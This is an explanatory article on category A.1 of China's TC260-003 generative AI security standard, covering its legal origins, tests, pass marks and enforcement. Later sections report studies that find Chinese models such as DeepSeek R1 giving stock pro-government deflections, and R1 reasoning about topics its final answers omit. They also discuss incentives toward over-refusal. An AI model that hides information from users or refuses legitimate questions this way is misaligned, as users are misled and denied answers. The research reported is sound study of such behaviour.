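# "Content violating core socialist values" in China's generative AI security standard TC260-003

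## Background: how an official list of values became a rule for chatbots, 2012 to 2023

TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from February 2024, describes what companies offering generative AI to the public must keep out of their training data and their models' answers. The first of its five groups of risk, category A.1, is content that violates the core socialist values, and it lists eight kinds, from subversion to false information. People argue about A.1 because it includes both terrorist propaganda, which most governments restrict, and speech that harms the image of the state, which in many countries is ordinary political criticism. Some see the category as a safety rule, while others see it as state censorship.

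### The twelve values

The core socialist values are twelve words that the Chinese Communist Party adopted at its 18th National Congress in November 2012. Hu Jintao, the outgoing general secretary, listed them in three groups of four in his report to the Congress. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the nation. Freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are goals for society, and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship are values for individual citizens.

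A chatbot that argued for contested elections would not be upholding the values, even though "democracy" and "freedom" are both on the list. In the Party's usage, democracy means rule by the people under Party leadership, with no competition between parties for power. Within months of the Congress, the leadership circulated an internal memorandum, known to outsiders as Document No. 9, that warned officials against the promotion of Western constitutional democracy.

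At first the list was Party doctrine and had no legal force. Legislators then began to write the phrase "core socialist values" into law. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 commits the state to spreading these values, in a clause that is now Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025). The general part of the civil code included the phrase in 2017, and a constitutional amendment added the values to Article 24 in March 2018. These clauses are declarations that don't define the twelve words, and it is hard to see how a company could breach them.

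The prohibitions are older than the list of values and came from other texts. In September 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 292, which DigiChina translates as *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000). Twelve years before the Congress, its Article 15 already barred nine kinds of online content, including subversion of state power, harm to the honour of the state, rumours that disturb social order, and obscenity. The Cybersecurity Law has its own list, now in Article 13, which forbids using a network to incite subversion or separatism, advocate terrorism or extremism, promote ethnic hatred, spread violent or pornographic material, or invent false information that disturbs the economic and social order. Most of category A.1 is recognisable in that list. The values supply only the category's heading, so the lists are a much better guide than the twelve words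 to what a Chinese model may not produce.

### Delegated censorship and the 2020 Provisions

Companies, rather than the state itself, delete most of what disappears from the Chinese internet. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the arrangement as delegated. The government sets limits, technology companies monitor their own platforms and remove content that breaks those limits, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Pan and Xu define censorship as content restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out. It is disputed whether that word fits everything in category A.1, but there is little doubt about the mechanism, and Chinese state media report on it openly. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* relayed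 the CAC's account of a campaign that removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content. Its stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. The CAC also reported that the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output.

Under this delegation, the company rather than the regulator has to decide in each case whether a sentence harms the national image or spreads a rumour. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a lawyers' commentary, observes that the boundaries are hard to draw and that providers could be too cautious or too relaxed. Caution seems safer for a company if the regulator punishes it for content it misses but seldom for content it removes needlessly.

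The CAC's Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, in force since 1 March 2020, are the fullest statement of the limits on online content in general. The CAC stated that the scheme's foundation is the cultivation of core socialist values, and it sorted content into three grades (translated in Hao (2024), *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*). Article 5 covers content that the state encourages, such as explanations of Xi Jinping Thought and material that carries forward the core socialist values.

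Article 6 covers illegal information, of which there are eleven types. Nobody may produce, copy or publish content that:

1. opposes the basic principles of the constitution;
2. endangers national security, discloses state secrets, subverts state power or damages national unity;
3. harms the honour or interests of the state;
4. distorts or denies the deeds of heroes and martyrs, or insults them;
5. promotes terrorism or extremism;
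6. incites ethnic hatred or discrimination;
7. undermines state religious policy, or spreads heretical teachings or superstition;
8. spreads rumours and disturbs the economic and social order;
9. spreads obscenity, gambling, violence or terror, or instigates crime;
10. insults or slanders others, or infringes their privacy and other rights;
11. falls under any other prohibition in laws or administrative regulations.

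Article 7 adds nine types of unhealthy information: exaggerated headlines; gossip and scandal; improper comment on disasters; sexual innuendo; gore and cruelty; incitement to discriminate against groups or regions; vulgar and tasteless content; material that might lead minors into unsafe acts or bad habits; and anything else that harms the online "ecology".

Producers must not make illegal content, whereas they must "prevent and resist" unhealthy content. Platforms must not spread illegal content, must guard against unhealthy content, and must act at once, keep records and report to the authorities when they find either. Article 11 also bars unhealthy content specifically from prominent places such as home pages, pop-up windows and lists of trending searches, which suggests that the CAC expected some of it to remain in less prominent places. TC260-003 later borrowed both lists under a single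 term, "illegal and unhealthy information", and largely dropped the distinction in severity between them.

The 2020 Provisions are based partly on Decree 292, and in July 2026 the CAC released a draft revision of that decree for comment. Mok (2026), in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*, summarises the draft as requiring providers to keep verifying users' account information.

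### The Interim Measures of 2023

The 2020 Provisions were designed for platforms that carry what people write. They fit chatbots badly, because the user only asks and the company's own system writes the reply. In April 2023, less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. Seven bodies, including the ministries of education, science and public security, issued the final version in July. These Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023.

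Article 9 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's translation, makes providers responsible as producers of online information content. Under the 2020 Provisions, a social media company is a manager of other people's posts, and its main duty is to catch illegal content. A chatbot company is instead treated like the author of a post, so the flat ban on producing illegal information applies to it directly.

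Officials justified the Measures by citing false information, violations of personal data rights, data security, and bias and discrimination as problems with generative AI. They did not include subversion among these problems in their question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, available on the website of the Fushun Public Security Bureau, a local police authority. Yet the first specific duty in the Measures, Article 4(1), is to uphold the core socialist values, and its list of prohibited content begins with politics. Services must not generate content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system; endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image; incites separatism or undermines national unity and social stability; advocates terrorism or extremism; promotes ethnic hatred and ethnic discrimination; or contains violence, obscenity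 or "fake and harmful information". Category A.1 of TC260-003 repeats this list almost unchanged, with ethnic discrimination moved to a separate category.

The Chinese sentence ends by describing all of this as content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. One English version, Digital Policy Alert's *China*, omits those words, which makes Article 4(1) read as a new, free-standing code for AI rather than a reminder of existing bans.

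#### What changed between the draft and the final text

Commentators often describe the final Measures as a softening of the April draft, which is accurate on truthfulness but only partly accurate on values, as the side-by-side Chinese texts in Cai (2023), *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, show.

Article 4(1) of the draft required generated content to "reflect" (体现) core socialist values, in the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Taken literally, this applied even to non-political content, such as a recipe. The final text instead requires those who provide and use the service to "uphold" (坚持) the values. An answer no longer has to display them, as long as it contains nothing on the list of prohibited content.

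But the list of banned content grew. The final version added references to national security and interests, the nation's image and social stability. The drafters removed one broad item, content that "may upset economic order or social order", and narrowed another from subversion to inciting subversion. It is hard to call the result more permissive on political speech.

The final measures relaxed the draft's requirement of truthfulness. Article 4(4) of the draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer could have guaranteed in 2023 because language models so often generated false statements. The final Article 4(5) asks providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to increase transparency and make content more accurate and reliable. The drafters relaxed the rules on training data in the same way. The April draft required providers to be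 able to ensure that their data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, while the final July version requires effective measures to improve those qualities. Article 4(1) still lists false information, but now as 虚假有害信息, which puts "false" next to "harmful" without a conjunction. If information must be both false and harmful to fall under that clause, a harmless mistake about a date does not violate it.

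Providers have to make an effort to be accurate, but they "must not generate" the content listed in Article 4(1), even if they tried to prevent it. Article 14 softens this somewhat by setting out what a provider must do after a failure: stop the generation, remove the content, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. The draft gave providers three months to retrain the model, while the final text only requires them to act promptly.

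#### Assessment, filing and penalties

Article 17 requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before launch. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase from earlier CAC rules on services where people can air opinions or organise, such as forums and chat groups. The draft would have imposed these requirements on every generative AI product offered to the public.

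A filing (*beian*) places something on record, and Chinese law distinguishes it from a permit. The Measures cover permits separately, in Article 23. On paper, a company informs the CAC and the CAC takes note. In practice, filing works much like a licence, because a company can fail to pass. Conventus Law warns that regulators may comment on an assessment report or ask for changes to it, and describes the first eleven providers as having "passed" on 31 August 2023. Filing also no longer applies only to algorithms. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that the CAC now announces completed filings for generative AI services themselves, which providers make through local cyberspace offices.

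Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Pan and Xu therefore overstate the rule when they write that the Measures require government approval of all Chinese language models before release. A laboratory can train and study an unfiltered model, and the Measures do not apply until the public can use it.

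Article 21 sets penalties mostly by referring to other laws, starting with the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, the authorities may issue warnings, circulate criticism or order corrections, and they may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Violations can also lead to public security penalties or criminal prosecution. The draft had included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and the power to terminate a service, and PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) interprets their removal as a sign of encouragement to the industry. This may be right, but fines under the Cybersecurity Law remained available, and those for failing to remove illegal content rose with the amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026).

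### TC260 and the force of a technical document

By August 2023 companies had a duty to assess their models but no agreed way of doing it. Article 4(1) names kinds of content but sets no number of test questions and no pass mark. That task fell to National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards under the national standards administration. The CAC and other authorities, not TC260, issue licences and impose penalties. TC260's drafting groups include companies that have to comply with its standards. The preface of TC260-003, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI as drafters, along with universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

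TC260 issued a technical document, which was quicker to produce than a national standard. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, explains that a technical document does not need an open call for drafting organisations, and that TC260 chose this form because companies urgently needed guidance on complying with the Measures. No European company was among the principal drafters, but foreign firms could ask questions at closed briefings and send comments by email.

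TC260-003 is a weak legal instrument. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest in the Chinese system, followed by the State Council's administrative regulations and then by rules that ministries and agencies issue. The Interim Measures belong to this third level, but they still bind companies. Standards are a different kind of instrument. Mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with GB, are binding, and Article 11 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to meet their requirements. Recommended national standards, marked GB/T, are in principle voluntary unless another rule or a contract makes them compulsory. A TC260 technical document is not a national standard, although Conventus Law called the October 2023 draft of TC260-003 China's first national standard on the subject. The actual national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, came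 out in April 2025 and is a recommended one.

Companies treat TC260-003 as binding because its fourth chapter ties it to the filing procedure. Providers that file should assess themselves by the document's methods and submit the report. The first chapter also offers the text to the regulator as a reference for judging how safe a service is. A company that ignored TC260-003 would not in itself break any statute, but it would go to the CAC without the report that the document calls for. Under Article 17, it cannot lawfully offer a public chatbot of the relevant kind until it has completed assessment and filing.

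## The 2024 document: eight kinds of prohibited content and the tests for them

TC260 published a draft of the document on 11 October 2023, less than two months after the Interim Measures took effect, and the final version on 29 February 2024. The basic design stayed the same. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) already listed 31 risks in five classes and set the same pass marks as the final text.

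The drafters did tighten some rules. They added a duty to suspend users who keep entering prohibited content, and they advised companies to update their keyword lists weekly and their test questions monthly. The draft had barred training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The final text extends this to information blocked under regulations and "policy documents", a vaguer category, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* points out.

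Other rules became easier to meet. The draft prohibited errors in a model's output, while the final text requires only technical measures to reduce them. The sizes given for the keyword library and the question banks are recommendations in the final text, but they read as requirements in the English translation of the draft.

The preface names 35 organisations as drafters, 17 of them companies. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body, comes first on the list. Foreign companies had less influence, though SESEC reports that a few objected at the closed briefings.

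### A.1 among the 31 risks

Appendix A sorts the risks into five categories, which follow the five paragraphs of Article 4 of the Interim Measures in order. Category A.5 matters only for services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information or psychological counselling. For each risk, TC260 recommends a minimum number of keywords and test questions:

| Category | Risks | Keywords per risk | Output test questions per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk |
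|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | none | 20 | none |
| A.4 Rights of other people | 7 | none | 20 | none |
| A.5 Accuracy and reliability | 2 | none | 20 | none |

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the May 2024 draft of the national standard, calls political censorship the "bottom line" of these rules. That draft largely repeats TC260-003, but the table only partly supports the claim. Copyright and privacy get less attention than A.1, but discrimination gets as many questions per risk and, because it covers nine risks, slightly more in total. A.1 comes clearly first only in the keyword library.

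### The eight items

The text of A.1 is short. It covers content that involves:

- a) inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system;
- b) endangering national security and interests, or damaging the country's image;
- c) inciting secession, or undermining national unity and social stability;
- d) promoting terrorism or extremism;
- e) promoting ethnic hatred;
- f) promoting violence, obscenity or pornography;
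- g) spreading false and harmful information;
- h) anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit.

The Chinese wording of a) to d) in TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) is identical to that of Article 4(1), which Cai reproduces. TC260 defines none of the terms. The best available guide to how the drafters understood them is a set of sample questions that one key drafting body helped write and that went on sale in 2024 as a supplement to the standard. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes what the questions treat as violations. The questions aren't part of the document, and a company may write its own, but they show how broadly the eight items can be interpreted.

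Item a) shares its name with an offence in Chinese criminal law. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison for that offence, based on his essays and a petition for constitutional reform, so "incitement" need not involve a call to violence. The sample questions even test whether a model identifies human rights advocacy as a potential threat to state power.

Item b) combines two very different things, national security and the country's image, in a single risk. Every state protects some security secrets, but few prohibit harm to the country's image. "Image" seems broader than the state's "honour" and interests, the terms used in the 2020 Provisions, since accurate news about a mining disaster could damage it. The 2024 document does not exempt true statements. In the sample questions, negative foreign opinion of China counts as a possible risk to national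 security.

In the Chinese text of item c), "inciting" may apply to the whole phrase or only to secession. If it applies only to secession, a model can break the rule by giving an answer that undermines unity or stability, even if it incites nobody. China Media Project found sample questions about Taiwan's democratisation and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under this item.

Item d) is the first on the list to cover content that most governments restrict. Terrorist propaganda, for example, is illegal in many democracies. But "extremism" is a looser term, and the sample questions include academic research and public artworks as possible cases of terrorism and extremism. A foreign regulator could agree with the text of d) and still object to much of what a Chinese company tests for under it.

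The drafters changed the wording of the next three items slightly. Item e) covers only ethnic hatred, whereas the October draft also included ethnic discrimination, which had its own entry in the second category. Many countries outlaw incitement to ethnic hatred, with the United States as the main exception. Item f) adds the word "promoting" to violence and pornography, so an account of a battle in a history lesson should be allowed. Item g) adds "spreading" to the Measures' phrase about false and harmful information, but it has no test for harm and does not specify who decides what is false. It could cover both a rumour about a bank run and an unwelcome death toll, though only the first resembles what most countries would restrict.

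TC260 created item h) from the closing words of Article 4(1), which describe the whole list, by treating them as an eighth kind of content. The item covers prohibitions that A.1 does not name, such as insults to heroes and martyrs, gambling, and attacks on the state's religious policy. Because the item specifies no content of its own, a company has to find these prohibitions in other laws. The document still recommends at least 200 keywords and 50 output test questions for it.

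So a) to c) are mainly political, although they also cover real threats to security, while d) to f) have counterparts in many other countries. CSET makes a similar distinction for the whole document. Its examples of internationally recognised risks are algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, none of which is in A.1.

Chinese lawyers differ on what complies. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that used TC260-003 to settle disputed verdicts, in which three legal experts independently judged 249 questions and answers. Their agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. The questions also covered the other categories and the Chinese constitution, so the figure does not measure agreement on A.1 alone.

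### Rules for training data and for users

A company must check each source of training data twice. Before collecting from a source, it must assess the content, and it may not collect if more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy information. After collecting, it must check again, and it may not train on the material if it exceeds the same limit. The draft called for a "blacklist" of such sources. The final text drops that word and keeps the limit, but it doesn't specify whether to count pages, sentences or words.

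The limit applies to a source as a whole, so a foreign newspaper with many articles critical of China could be excluded entirely, including its sports coverage. Although "illegal and unhealthy information" officially means the twenty types in the 2020 Provisions, according to a note it refers mainly to the 29 risks in A.1 to A.4. The two lists overlap only in part, as Conventus Law observed of the draft. Taken literally, the note also makes copyright infringement count towards the 5%.

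The ban on blocked information has no such threshold. A note in the draft cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, as then numbered, which lets regulators have prohibited foreign information blocked. A particular page's content may not matter. Read strictly, the rule would seem to exclude all of Wikipedia, which China has blocked in every language since 2019.

The company must then filter the remaining data with keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into permitted and prohibited) and manual spot checks. The Chinese text requires it to adequately filter all of its data, while CSET's translation requires it to "thoroughly filter out all illegal and unhealthy information". The Chinese wording fits better with the later tests, which allow a small share of violations.

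Besides filtering, companies must give their annotators, the people who label examples for training, written rules for each of the 31 risks. At least one reviewer must approve every label that concerns safety. During training, companies must treat safety as one of the main measures of the quality of a model's answers. Once the service is running, they must check what users type in every conversation and steer the model towards "positive" content.

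If a user enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day, or is obviously trying to make the model produce such material, the company must take measures such as suspending the user's service. Article 14 of the Interim Measures already allowed suspension for users who engage in illegal activities. TC260-003 extends it to "unhealthy" input, which under the 2020 Provisions includes vulgar content and gossip about scandals.

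### How a company tests its data and its model

A company may run the tests itself or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the assessment and for its legal part.

Training data must pass two tests. In the first, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must contain none of the 31 risks. In the second, the company checks a sample of at least 10% of all its data with keywords, classifiers and other technical means, and at least 98% of the sample must pass. This threshold is higher, presumably because software misses violations that a human reader would notice.

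The company tests the model's answers with a bank of 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the answers, then repeats the process with keywords and again with a classifier. At least 90% of the answers must pass each time. A separate refusal test draws at least 300 questions from each of two 500-question banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the must-refuse questions and may refuse no more than 5% of the must-answer ones.

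All of these are plain questions. As Bit Wise notes, the tests do not require anyone to try to trick the model into a prohibited answer, so a model could pass them and still give such an answer when a user rephrases a question.

#### "Shall" and "should"

Chinese standards use 应 ("shall") for requirements and 宜 ("should") for recommendations, and under section 9.1 a missed recommendation does not affect the overall result of the assessment. The pass rates are all requirements, but the sizes of the keyword list and question banks are all recommendations, including the 10,000 keywords, the 2,000 output questions and the minimum numbers for each risk. CSET's English translation omits the "should" for the bank of 500 must-refuse questions, which makes that size look compulsory.

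A company with 6,000 keywords could therefore still report that it fully meets the requirements. But it needs at least 1,000 output questions and 300 questions in each refusal bank, because it must draw samples of those sizes for the tests. The banks must also cover the risks assigned to them, whatever their size.

Failing a "shall" requirement does not lead to automatic rejection either. The overall result becomes "partially met", and the company explains what it has done and how it plans to comply. The document does not specify what the CAC does with such a report.

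#### A worked example for A.1

This example uses the recommended minimums but does not come from TC260. Suppose a company's 2,000 output questions include only 50 on each of the eight A.1 risks, or 400 in total. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about 200 questions on A.1. If a model produces prohibited content in response to half of these and makes no other mistakes, it has 100 failures and a qualified rate of 90%, which is enough to pass.

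The must-refuse test is much stricter. The eight A.1 risks, with 20 questions each, account for 160 of the 500 questions, or about 96 in a sample of 300. To reach a 95% refusal rate, a model can answer at most 15 of the 300. A model that answered half of the A.1 questions and refused all the rest would give 48 answers, for a refusal rate of 84%. To pass, it would have to refuse at least 81 of the 96.

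The lenient result in the first test depends on how the company fills its bank. The minimums for all 31 risks add up to only 1,130 questions, and the company can choose how to allocate the other 870. If it used all of them for A.1, a model that failed half of its A.1 questions would score about 68%.

### Why silence also fails

A model that declined every sensitive question would do very well on both the output test and the must-refuse test, because a refusal contains no prohibited content, and a cautious company might be happy to sell it. The must-answer bank rules out such a model. It covers thirteen subjects: China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs" (people the state honours for dying in its wars and revolutions), as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Most of these are close to something that A.1 or A.2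 prohibits.

The 5% limit on refusals makes it hard for a model to avoid these subjects entirely. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 per subject, a sample of 300 will include about 12 on each. The limit for that sample is 15 refusals, so a model could refuse every question about martyrs and still pass. If it also refused every question about history, it would have about 24 refusals and fail.

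The must-answer test counts only refusals, whatever the answers contain, but an answer that undermines national unity or damages the country's image fails the output test. A model asked how China chooses its leaders adds to its refusal count if it declines to answer, and risks violating item a) or b) if it says the system lacks legitimacy. Developers therefore have to give the model an acceptable account of the subject, through training data or later correction, whereas the older rules mainly required platforms to remove content.

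TC260 did not define a refusal, so it is unclear how to count a reply that withholds the requested help without openly refusing. It also did not list the questions that belong in each question bank. Section 7 requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to induce prohibited content, and to answer all others normally. A company has to decide for itself whether a neutral question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests is obviously extreme, belongs under history, or is better left out of both banks.

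Specialised services have an exemption that was not in the draft. A chatbot for a particular field may leave out must-answer questions on subjects it does not cover, but the company must then add those subjects to the must-refuse bank. For example, a tax adviser's chatbot that leaves out questions on the Cultural Revolution is supposed to refuse to discuss it.

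## How companies apply the category, and the national standard of 2025

Category A.1 affects a chatbot at four stages: when the company chooses training data, when it fine-tunes the model, when it screens conversations, and when the CAC tests the service before launch. Companies say little in public about this work, so most of the evidence comes from standards, press interviews and outside tests of finished models.

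### Choosing and filtering the data

A language model first learns from a very large collection of text, in a stage called pre-training. TC260-003 limits how much of that text may be illegal or unhealthy, and a companion national standard, GB/T 45652, covers the filtering in more detail. Its draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), covers 29 risks, again with violations of the core socialist values first. Companies must record where each sample came from, including the web page's address, and search the data for the listed risks with keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.

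For pre-training, the draft requires companies to "adequately" filter out samples in which they have found a listed risk, which seems to leave room for a few to remain. If companies use text written by another AI system for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model with smaller sets of examples, they must filter out everything that contains a listed risk. Developers often train new models on the answers of stronger ones, and an American model's answer about Taiwan could easily violate A.1. China issued the final standard in April 2025, and its details may differ from the draft's.

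Companies can also start from officially curated data, such as the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, a collection of Chinese online text that reached version 4.0 in 2026. Using this corpus presumably makes the data checks easier to pass, but the curators' decisions about what to leave out then also affect the model.

### Teaching the model what to answer

Filtering can keep a model from learning some facts, but developers teach it how to respond to questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests mainly in fine-tuning, with examples that annotators have written or graded. The standard for this work is GB/T 45674, also issued in April 2025. In an editorial note to its translation of the draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, CSET explains that "safety" there covers physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also censorship of content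 that criticises Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

GB/T 45654-2025, the successor to TC260-003, separates training examples for skills, such as translation, from those for safe answers. Annotators must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and they may not review their own labels. If a spot check finds illegal or unhealthy information among the skill examples, the company must discard the whole batch.

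The 2025 standard also suggests that a company collect questions that can make its own model produce prohibited content, use them to improve the model, and test it again. TC260-003 did not mention this practice, which is closer to a deliberate search for weaknesses than asking the plain questions of the 2024 tests. The 2025 standard offers it only as an example of a suitable measure.

### Screening conversations

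Once a service is running, software checks what users type, and many companies also check the answers. When users asked about 4 June 1989, Baidu's Ernie told them to try a different question, and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen replied that it had not yet learned how to answer, according to a July 2024 Financial Times article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Such stock replies could come from a filter or from the model itself, and users can't easily tell which.

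Both TC260-003 and its successor define model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. The output test applies to these unfiltered answers, so a company that relied on a filter between the model and the user might fail the test even if no prohibited content reached users. This gives developers a strong reason to build the restrictions into the model.

### Review by the CAC

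A company's self-assessment is only part of the review. According to the Financial Times article, CAC officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others with long lists of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. NBC Chicago's account of the article says that local CAC officials did the testing.

An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a special CAC team came to the office and carried out the audit in a conference room. The company failed the first time for reasons that weren't clear to its staff, so they asked other companies what to change. The employee said the process takes "a bit of guessing and adjusting." The company passed on its second attempt, months after the process began.

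This is one anonymous account from 2024, and other companies may have had an easier time. But it suggests that the published pass marks are only a partial guide to what the CAC wants. A company can score well on the question banks it wrote itself, then fail on questions it has never seen. If the CAC doesn't explain the failure, the company will probably restrict its model more than it needs to. The limit on refusals partly offsets this, and people who help companies through the process told the Financial Times that the CAC applied such a limit in its own tests.

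#### How many services have passed

Large numbers of services now complete the procedure. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 new filings for 2025 and a total of 748 at the end of that year. The latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 on 31 October 2026. Subtraction gives the other figures in this table:

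| Period | Newly filed services | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 302 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

These are completed filings. The totals don't reveal how many companies failed, gave up or needed several attempts.

Another 955 applications had registered with local offices by the end of October. They use models that have already been reviewed and filed, which they call through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). Each must display its model's name and filing number. Foreign companies can enter the market by a similar route. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) notes that Apple Intelligence was approved for launch in China on the condition that Apple build Alibaba's Qwen into its operating systems. The restrictions in a few widely used models can therefore reach users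 of hundreds of other products.

The growth in filings fits a wider relaxation of policy towards the industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras, including a "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022 and a "Catch-Up Era" from then until early 2025, when the government loosened restrictions to help the economy. Both the Interim Measures and TC260-003 date from the Catch-Up Era. The government evidently thought it could encourage AI companies and still control what their models produce.

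### Where the restrictions sit

Outside researchers can partly separate the effects of a model's training from those of the filters around it. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set in training), anyone can run the model on their own computers without the company's filters. Any refusals or omissions that remain must then come from the training.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released for download in January 2025, is the best-studied case. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) took 96 categories of sensitive topic from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and threw out any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They kept the questions that R1 would not properly answer, about 10,030 in English. Both the downloadable model and DeepSeek's online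 chatbot had the restrictions.

R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these questions. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard positive statement about China. Asked for the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Such deflections suit the tests in TC260-003 very well because they aren't open refusals and contain nothing that A.1 prohibits. The researchers had selected these questions because R1 restricted them, so the percentages don't show how often R1 restricts sensitive questions in general.

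For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025 to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from the same archive. Only 12 topics produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, about 11%, the model's written reasoning addressed the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. None of the 20 comparison topics, all unrelated to China, produced either result.

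The gap between R1's reasoning and its answers is good evidence that it could discuss a subject but avoided it. The researchers had access only through the API, so they could not tell whether training or a filter was responsible. Their claim that R1 also removes analytical language from its answers is weaker. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, treated that model's reply as the answer R1 should have given, and counted the words that R1 had left out. The most common were "review", "dimension" and "objective". A model uses such words when it plans an answer, so a text based on the plan would naturally contain more of them.

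Filters also block some requests before a model can respond. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. They asked 19 models to turn each claim into a social media post, using four differently worded English prompts per claim, or 200 per model. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 before its model Kimi K3 could respond, and no other provider in the study did this.

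Kimi K3 complied with about 24% of the prompts, and the blocks account for a little over a third of the roughly 152 failures. In the other failures, Kimi K3 declined or wrote something milder than the claim. This could reflect training or a less visible filter, and Quelle and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, was an exception among the Chinese models, complying almost as often with the critical claims as with harmless ones. A Chinese company can evidently release a model that writes such posts in English, at least for users abroad, where the Interim Measures don't apply.

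None of these studies proves that A.1 caused the restrictions. DeepSeek would have had to follow the Interim Measures and older content rules even if TC260 had never written its document, and a model can learn official views from Chinese text without deliberate training. But R1's stock replies are hard to explain as an unintended result of its training data.

### What the national standard changed

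DeepSeek also helped to write the next version of the rules. It appears among the drafting organisations of GB/T 45654-2025, though it was not on the list for TC260-003. The new standard keeps the eight items of A.1 almost word for word. Most of the changes concern how firmly a rule applies:

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| List of risks, including A.1 | "Normative" appendix | Appendix "for reference" |
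| 90% of outputs free of listed risks | Required | Required |
| Pass marks for training data and refusals | Required | Reference appendix |
| Sizes of keyword list and question banks | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Training on information blocked in China | Banned | No rule |
| Guiding the model towards "positive" content | Required | No rule |
| Suspending users | After three violations in a row or five in a day | Company sets and announces the number |
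| Models that run on a user's device | No specific rule | Keyword checks and logs required |

#### What became looser

Appendix A is now "for reference", but the change has limited practical effect. A company must still show that at least 90% of its model's outputs are acceptable, and a note to that rule defines acceptable outputs as those without any of the 31 risks in the appendix. Article 4(1) of the Interim Measures also still prohibits most of the same content, so a company that ignored A.1 would soon be in trouble with the CAC.

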